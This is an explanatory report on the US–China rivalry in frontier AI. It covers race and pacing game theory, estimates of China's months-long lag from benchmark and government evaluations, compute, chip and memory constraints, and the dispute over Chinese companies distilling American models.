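# The United States and China as the Two Leading Powers in Frontier AI, and What This Means for Racing and Safety

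## What is meant by a two-country race in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build nearly all of them. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, puts China's best models only months behind. Many people in Washington describe this as a race between the two countries. The description matters for safety because a developer that fears a rival has a reason to spend less time reducing the risks of its systems. These risks range from help with cyberattacks or the design of pathogens to a loss of human control over the systems, and nobody yet knows how to rule them out.

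### Speed, leads and safety

Compute is the computing capacity that chips, data centres and electricity provide for AI systems. Developers use it to train a model, run it for users, and carry out experiments to develop the next one.

A lead is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. People who look at the same models can disagree about how long it is. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", much longer than the lead of months that Kahl and Mitre describe.

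Safety investment covers the money, staff, compute and time that a developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause harm. Time is included because delay is often the largest burden. A company that holds back a finished model for three months of testing may spend little on the tests themselves, but if it had a six-month lead, it loses half of that lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares safety to a tax on capability for this reason. The comparison fits delay well, but it fits less well when the same research makes a model both safer and more reliable, since customers may pay for reliability.

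Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might get there first. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could so that safety work keeps up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) defines these ideas more exactly in a model of two firms. Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate between zero and one. If that rate is 0.4 a year, a leader that races pulls away from the threshold by 0.6 every year, and it must slow to an average of 0.4 to stop the gap from growing. Pacing therefore does not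 require a firm to stop, although a firm can pace by alternating sprints and pauses.

Some definitions of an AI race include reduced safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes an AI race as developers or states building and deploying rapidly for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". That is reasonable in a catalogue of risks, but it assumes a link between racing and lower safety that needs evidence. The definition above refers only to speed and motive, and leaves open whether racing lowers safety and by how much.

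### Three contests under one name

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff with no fixed end point, and an American company's most pressing rival is usually another American company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies. This competition can harm safety even without a foreign threat. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adopts Amanda Askell and colleagues' description of the problem, in which all developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. OpenAI expressed the same worry in its Charter, a statement of the company's principles, which warns of late-stage development becoming a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

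States compete for economic and military power. Kahl and Mitre count five contests between the United States and China, and three concern the use of AI: by armed forces and intelligence agencies, across the economy, and in other countries as they choose whose technology to build on. A country can do well in these three with models somewhat behind the best. China, for instance, leads the world in installing industrial robots. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) therefore recommends that the United States prepare for a long effort to adopt AI rather than a short race to one invention, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a contest that can have several winners. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which is testimony to Congress, says Chinese policymakers also aim to compete in this way, though this is disputed.

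The third contest is a supposed race to a decisive system, one that would give its first owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. That system could be artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research institute RAND, require only that it can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Roussel and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, but add that no definition has general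 agreement. It is therefore unclear what would count as finishing the race. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, while a few writers hold that AGI already exists.

The usual argument that arriving first would be decisive starts from AI systems that can do AI research. They help build better systems, which do the research better still, and the cycle speeds up into what writers call an intelligence explosion. A country that entered it a few months before its rival might gain a lead far larger than a few months of ordinary progress would give. On the more alarming accounts, it could then find its rival's missile submarines or build a missile defence that lets no missiles through, and so neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent. Each step is disputed. Rendall and colleagues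 report the objections that new ideas must still pass through procurement and production, that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against superintelligence, and that spies could make any advantage short-lived.

Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute in Australia says that whether AI development is a race depends on whether AI will be a "super weapon" more important than nuclear arms, and on whether the two countries are in an existential struggle like the Second World War or a contest for advantage like the Cold War. It mattered a great deal who had the first atomic bomb in 1945, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference.

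Losing the third contest could do more lasting harm than losing either of the other two. A company that loses customers can try again with its next model, and a country that is slow to adopt AI can catch up, though with some losses. If the third contest is real, the loser may never get another chance, and a government that believed this might accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind. In practice, the contests also reinforce one another. All three depend on the same chips, and a company that wants lighter regulation for commercial reasons can argue that national survival requires it.

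### From the 2017 plan to the summits of 2026

American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China; The Wire China cites reports that a lead in AGI was part of the motive. Two years later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. R1 performed nearly as well as a leading OpenAI model only a few months older, which made the American lead look smaller.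 In 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the September summit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

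### Two simple games

Much of the theory about this rivalry is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most models of a two-country race, the players (those making the choices) are two states, each treated as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players on the grounds that few places have the compute and talent that superintelligence would need. They concede that a real state contains many actors playing smaller games within it, such as an American governing party that is also trying to win the next presidential election.

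A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. It need not be any player's favourite outcome. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Once both are at the same shop, neither wants to leave alone, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would rather they were both at the other.

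The table below replaces the friends with countries A and B. The middle column uses a simple arms race from *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A country loses 1 by building the weapon, and a country that has it alone takes 2 from the other. The last column adds a shared danger. If at least one country races, there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that each counts as a loss of 20, so each has an expected loss of 2 from the disaster. The numbers are illustrative.

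| Choices | Payoffs to A and B, no shared danger | Payoffs to A and B, shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A races, B paces | 1, −2 | −1, −4 |
| A paces, B races | −2, 1 | −4, −1 |
| Both race | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |

Without the shared danger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately, each of whom gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. If B paces, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by pacing and −1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −1, although each would get 0 if both paced. A promise from B to pace doesn't change A's choice, because A gains by racing even when it is certain that B will pace. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can help.

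The shared danger turns the game into a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes for the stag only if the other will. In the table, A now does better to pace if B paces (0 against −1), but still does better to race if B races (−3 against −4). There are two equilibria, both countries pacing or both racing. Both countries prefer the first, but suspicion stands in the way. With these numbers, A should pace only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Other writers call this a trust game or a trust dilemma, and they look for assurance, meaning some way for each side to see what the other is doing.

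One game becomes the other when the expected loss from the shared danger exceeds 1, the amount a country gains by racing alone. People who disagree about which game the two countries are in therefore largely disagree about how big the gain and the expected loss are. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, because a race would itself risk great-power war and loss of control. Abraham and colleagues include both games in one model and leave the reader to judge whether the prize outweighs the risk.

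Each government's choice depends on how large it believes the expected loss to be. Suppose A puts the loss at 2 and B puts it at 0.5. B still gains by racing whatever A does, so B races, and A's best reply is to race as well. In this table, then, one worried government is not enough to prevent a race. Abraham and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that both countries see the risks alike. The table also treats the two countries as equals, gives each a single choice, and assumes that the danger is no greater when both race than when only one does. Richer models relax some of these assumptions and give different results.

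### Why the number of leading powers matters

The central question is whether having two leading powers makes careful development harder or easier than having one or many. Two governments can watch each other, and only those two need to sign an agreement. But no higher authority could enforce it, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly level.

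A single leader would have no close rival, so it could wait, though it might not choose to. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home or provoke China to attack before the monopoly was complete.

With many leading countries, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional players would narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational, though they infer this from an earlier model and have not worked it out in their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when more firms in an industry share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. That result is also relevant to the two-country case, because each country has several competing developers, and a government that wanted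 to slow down would have to slow all of its developers.

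## How far ahead are the two countries, and how far apart?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI development. China is a fairly close second to the United States in the number of models, but a distant second in money and compute.

### Shares of models, money and compute

Two organisations supply most of the public figures. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks models, chips and companies, collects its country estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*. The investment figures below are Stanford's, as given in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

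| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | The Next Web |
| Share of the world's new AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI revenue (OpenAI and Anthropic together = 100) | 100, from two firms | about 10, from six firms | Epoch AI |

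South Korea came third in 2025 with five notable models, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Stanford HAI takes the list from a database whose curators hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. The list is therefore incomplete, and it counts a minor model the same as a flagship. Alibaba had 11 models on it and Anthropic only 7, although Epoch AI rates Anthropic's best model of that year above Alibaba's. The curators also keep adding older models, so totals from different editions of the survey don't match. The Next Web reports that China's count doubled from 15 in 2024, but Stanford's own chapter reports that releases fell in every major region.

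Training compute is harder to compare because the leading American companies no longer publish it. Stanford HAI finds that American models still use the most, but says the data cannot fully confirm this for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about 4 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much compute, yet the two models scored 147 and 145 on Epoch's index of capability, with overlapping margins of error. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and may have benefited from better methods, but the comparison shows that training compute alone is a poor guide to how capable a country's models are.

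The 72% in the table is based on where chips are located, but their users may be elsewhere, since a Chinese company can rent computers abroad. Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) through 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest sites are American too. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

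The investment figures probably exaggerate the gap between the countries, because they leave out the funds through which the Chinese state invests in companies. A machine-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts this investment at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is a little under $8 billion a year, enough to reduce the American advantage from 23 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The state may well have spent more in recent years, which would narrow the gap further, but the gap would still be very large. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, not far below all the private investment in Chinese AI in 2025.

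The revenue comparison understates the American total, since it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. It also understates how widely people use Chinese models, because DeepSeek earns nothing when someone runs one of its open-weight models on their own machines.

### A gap in months and a gap in per cent

China's models are only months behind those of the United States, despite this inequality in resources. Reports differ on the size of the gap and on whether to measure it in months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

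Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score. For every day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The top-scoring model was American throughout this period. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

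This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Epoch's series ends in December 2025, when the best Chinese score was 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year, scored 146.8, so the lag had grown to about eight months.

The series also doesn't separate nationality from business model. Nearly all of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, and Epoch AI finds a very similar gap between open and closed models in general. The lag may therefore partly reflect which models companies choose to release openly. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored no higher than the company's best open model, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

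Stanford's much-quoted figure of 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores much as chess federations rate players. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Under the standard chess formula, the higher-rated model wins a vote with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points. With a difference of 39 points, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

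The percentage means little, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, no model's chance of winning a vote would change, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. Converting the points into time is more informative. The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points equal roughly five months of progress, which is within Epoch's range. Much of the conflict between Stanford HAI's statement that the gap "has effectively closed" and Epoch's report of a seven-month lag therefore comes from the units.

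In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model on Arena by only 5 points, or less than a month's progress, while Epoch's estimate of China's lag has never fallen below four months. Arena records which answers users prefer, so if two models both answer an everyday question well, the votes will split almost evenly, even if one model is much better at a programming task that takes days. Developers can also tune a model to please Arena's voters. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues in which training on more Arena-style data improved results on tests derived from Arena, which suggests that a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

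Benchmarks like those behind Epoch's index have problems. Once the best models all score close to 100%, a test stops distinguishing between them, a problem researchers call saturation. Test questions also leak into training data and inflate the scores. A review cited by Stanford HAI found that between 2% and 42% of the questions in nine widely used benchmarks were invalid.

Neither method covers unreleased models. A company that finishes a model in January and releases it in June looks five months slower than it is. If American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is longer than the public one. If the leader began to delay releases for safety tests, its lead would also seem to shrink, even if its rival had made no progress.

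### What government testers found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results placed the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. Two of the nine were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model on them.

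To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI rescaled the abilities before publishing them, and on that scale V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

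The gap varied greatly between subjects. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but all the leading models score above 90% on these. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The scores were 46% and 79% on abstract puzzles, and 32% and 71% on cybersecurity challenges. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally. Giving less weight to cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did worst, would have produced a shorter estimated lag.

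CAISI's chart also shows the American lead widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes this, noting that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The size of the gap is less disputed than its trend, since CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch's average of seven.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills and reports a shorter lag, with a headline range of four to seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The paper compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months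 before. The models also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

These lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. According to UK AISI, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed in April 2026, and its results cannot predict whether open models will repeat them. If the leader speeds up, the capability gap can grow while the lag in months stays the same. By October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven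 months behind on its own cyber index.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much a single model's rank can vary. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that it was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ninth by September.

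Kimi K3 was much further from the top on cyber tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the hardest goal, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, although it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes call these results preliminary. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would get less help with an attack.

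### A leader and a follower

American models reached the frontier first in every comparison that measures the gap in months, and most estimates put Chinese models released in 2026 four to eight months behind. That gap is well short of the year or more that Trump claimed in September, and it is small enough that one delayed American release could use up much of the lead.

Each country has several leading companies. On Arena in March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, while the gap between Anthropic and ByteDance was 39 points. The leading Chinese developer has changed over time. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro had overtaken it by April 2026, and Moonshot had regained the lead in July.

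The payoff table in the previous section therefore fits this situation only roughly. A closer model would give one country a head start of some months, which it could use to work on safety or try to extend. The other country would have to choose between following at a distance and taking more risks to overtake. Models of two equals are still relevant because governments act on what they believe about the gap. If officials in both capitals read that the gap "has effectively closed", they may behave as if the countries were level, even if CAISI's figure of eight months is more accurate.

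## Why is frontier development concentrated in two countries?

Building a frontier model costs a lot before anyone uses it, and few countries have companies that can afford it. American companies can, because they sell to most of the world and investors back them heavily. Chinese companies spend far less. They stay within months of the frontier largely because it costs less to reproduce an advance than to make it first. They also have a big home market where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models.

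### What a frontier model costs

The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the record at the time of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. An earlier Epoch AI study found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%.

The final training run is the smaller part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50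 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That sum also covers running the models for customers.

Developing a model costs the same no matter how many people use it. OpenAI has around one billion users, so a development cost of $5 billion comes to $5 per user. A company with 20 million users would need $250 from each to cover the same cost. Rising development costs therefore favour companies that already have many customers, or whose investors expect them to gain many.

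The leading American companies have both money and chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expected the whole industry's capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in, so they need outside finance. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises a case study of Anthropic which found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Chips are scarcer than money for these companies. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI bought up capacity.

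Chinese companies can also raise money, though on a smaller scale and with more risk. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was at times worth more than $127 billion, according to Fortune (2026), although its revenue the year before was $106 million. Its shares fell by 40% in two days when its rival Moonshot released Kimi K3. The state also provides money, including a venture capital fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and other technologies, according to King's College London. Even so, Caixin Global (2025) reports that rising costs have forced several Chinese start-ups to stop competing to build general-purpose models.

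Chinese AI companies have a large market at home. China processed 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to official figures that Gordon (2026) reports. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. These figures measure use rather than revenue, and Chinese revenue is still far below American revenue.

### Electricity and researchers

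OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects to pass ten gigawatts in 2027. One gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion up front. A developer that wants to keep pace must raise money on this scale and find sites and grid connections quickly.

China is better placed for electricity than for chips. Gordon quotes an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who counts power generation among the country's advantages. But China also needs more power for the same work, because its chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that data centre at 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent at the end of 2025. Plentiful electricity can make up for some of the weakness of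 Chinese chips, but not for a shortage of them.

The two countries are more evenly matched in talent. China trains a great many engineers, but American companies can outbid Chinese ones for the researchers they want most. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The essay suggests that pay may be partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The United States therefore draws on China's supply of researchers as well as its own, but China still has enough to staff several strong companies.

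### Why Huawei cannot replace Nvidia

Chips are the tightest constraint on China. The table shows how much compute the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last row shows the total for all of China, derived from Epoch AI's estimates of legal imports, domestic production and smuggling.

| | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
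|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |
| All chips in China | just under 2 million |

OpenAI alone used nearly as much compute as all of China had. The estimates have wide margins of error, and Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, but many developers and many other uses of AI share China's total.

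Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes far fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, about four times as many. The average Nvidia chip can also do nearly seven times as much arithmetic. Huawei's expected output equals 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in computing power, and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6%.

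Memory supply limits how many AI chips China can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own HBM can supply only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory that suits only some tasks. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

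Lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, limits the quality of each chip China makes. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. China cannot buy these machines and probably will not have its own before 2030. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines that must print a layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors, the switches that do the computing, into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Huawei can compensate by using more silicon in each chip, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect.

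Software widens the practical gap. Nvidia has spent years improving the programs that developers use to run work on its chips, while Huawei's are less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on some measures. Performance in running a model for users often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. Huawei's best 2026 chip may match Nvidia's on memory speed per dollar, though Epoch AI assumed some of the prices behind this estimate. Huawei also links thousands of chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese processors, and Fortune reports that the model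 matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already train a model near the frontier.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, after official Nvidia exports to China paused. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Epoch AI reviewed more than 1,600 job postings at six Chinese AI companies and concluded that they still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives.

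A much larger supply of Chinese memory would not close the gap this decade. On an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* also concludes that Huawei cannot catch up, though he advocates export controls. An unexpected advance in Chinese lithography would undermine these forecasts.

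### How China stays close

If 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on things other than final training runs, a rival that already knew which ideas worked could in principle do without most of that compute. The rival gets some of that knowledge through diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader to the follower. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and companies can study one another's products. Anyone can take apart open-weight models and build on them. Sometimes developers start working on something because they hear that it is possible.

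The company accounts only partly support this idea. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share into final training runs, since they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax did, at 23% against OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's share was only 12%. Much of MiniMax's difference comes from one family of video models, and its share would also be about 12% without them. Both companies still spend most of their research compute on exploration, so they cannot simply be copying finished training recipes.

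New methods also take time to spread. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers). Several other companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. This helps explain why China can follow closely for years without catching up.

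Chinese developers have also found ways to make models more efficient. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory. Scarce compute gives a company a strong reason to look for such methods. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can adopt them. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Epoch AI's essay therefore considers methods that help the follower more than the leader, and finds distillation the most convincing candidate.

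### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to produce text like that of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on its answers and often its working. The student picks up skills that the teacher's developer may have spent months working out how to teach.

Distillation can pass on much of a model's ability, but smaller students lose more of it. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A student distilled from R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI judges that distillation might reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin because it comes from models and benchmarks that are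 hard to compare. Distillation also cannot replace all of the trial and error through which a model learns to reason.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges could have given MiniMax up to 100 billion tokens of training data, when about 4 billion can be enough to distil a model such as R1. Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate and common, but objects to the false accounts and to rivals taking its capabilities without permission.

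American government agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including in the United States, use distillation, and that calling it an attack was a double standard. There is also some borrowing in the other direction. Gordon reports that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen in training its Muse Spark model.

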